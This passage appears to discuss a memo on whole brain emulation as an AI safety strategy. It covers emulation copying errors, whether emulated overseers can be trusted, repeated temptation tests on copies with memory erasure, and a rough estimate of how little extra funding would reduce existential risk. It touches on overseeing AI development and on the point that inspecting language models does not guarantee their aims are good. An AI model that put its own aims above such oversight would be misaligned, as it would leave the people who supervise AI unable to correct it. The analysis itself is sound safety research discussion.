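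The most specific risk the memo describes is that an emulation would be inaccurate. Antidepressants alter people's emotional responses, sedatives such as benzodiazepines impair the formation of memories, and lack of sleep disrupts learning. If small chemical changes can do this, small errors in the rules by which an emulation learns might leave it recognisably the same person but with different emotions and judgement. According to the memo, an emulation could turn out to be "effectively drunk or insane". Scanning would also kill the person, at least temporarily, so a project could choose its overseers only from people who accepted this.

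Even a perfect copy of a person might be untrustworthy. People are not always reliable in ordinary life, and nobody knows how someone would behave after waking as software, meeting copies of themselves and gaining power over AI development. By contrast, according to the memo, developers can see much more of what happens inside language models and will have put far more work into designing, aligning and testing them. But neither that access nor that work guarantees that a model's aims are good.

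The memo is also sceptical about improving an emulation step by step until it becomes a superintelligence with human values. Making a person much cleverer is a bigger intervention than giving them a drug, and engineers would probably find the effects harder to interpret than those of changing an artificial system they had designed. The memo sees little need to study an emulation as a working example of human values, because researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and language models have learned a great deal about human morality from human writing.

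According to the memo, emulations would matter mainly during a worldwide halt to AI development. It puts the chance that emulations would be useful for safety in principle at 10 per cent, and the chance that politics would then permit such a halt at 10 per cent, or 1 per cent combined. If both hold, the assumption is that having emulations before the halt collapsed would cut the risk of existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. Spending $100 million before human-level AI would bring emulations forward by about nine days, which would determine whether they arrived before the collapse in about 0.3 per cent of such cases. Multiplying these figures gives a reduction in risk of 0.0003 percentage points. The two 10 per cent estimates are guesses, and the result is proportional to each.

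The best reply is that many of these objections concern whether an emulation era would happen rather than how safe it would be. If emulations did most of the paid work, they would have to be cheap, and designed AI could not yet have replaced them. Emulated overseers would then be as numerous, and perhaps as fast, as Bostrom's argument requires. Language models, which are more trustworthy according to the memo, would still be available to help, but they would be less capable than people and so could not oversee the second transition alone.

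Shulman's methods also answer part of the worry about trust. A government could put copies of an emulation through the same temptation a thousand times and erase the memory after each attempt, which nobody can do with a human candidate for a sensitive job. It could reject candidates who abused power in the tests and keep a saved copy of those who did not. This makes emulations easier to trust than biological people, but not necessarily easier to trust than AI, because developers can test language models repeatedly too.

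The copying errors that the memo describes would be harder to test for. Employers would soon notice an emulation that could not do its job, but many might want one that worked well and had lost some of its concern for other people. The original person would no longer be alive for comparison, so testers would have to rely on records and on the judgement of friends and family. Trials on mice could test whether an emulation still remembers a maze, but they could not test for human traits such as keeping promises.
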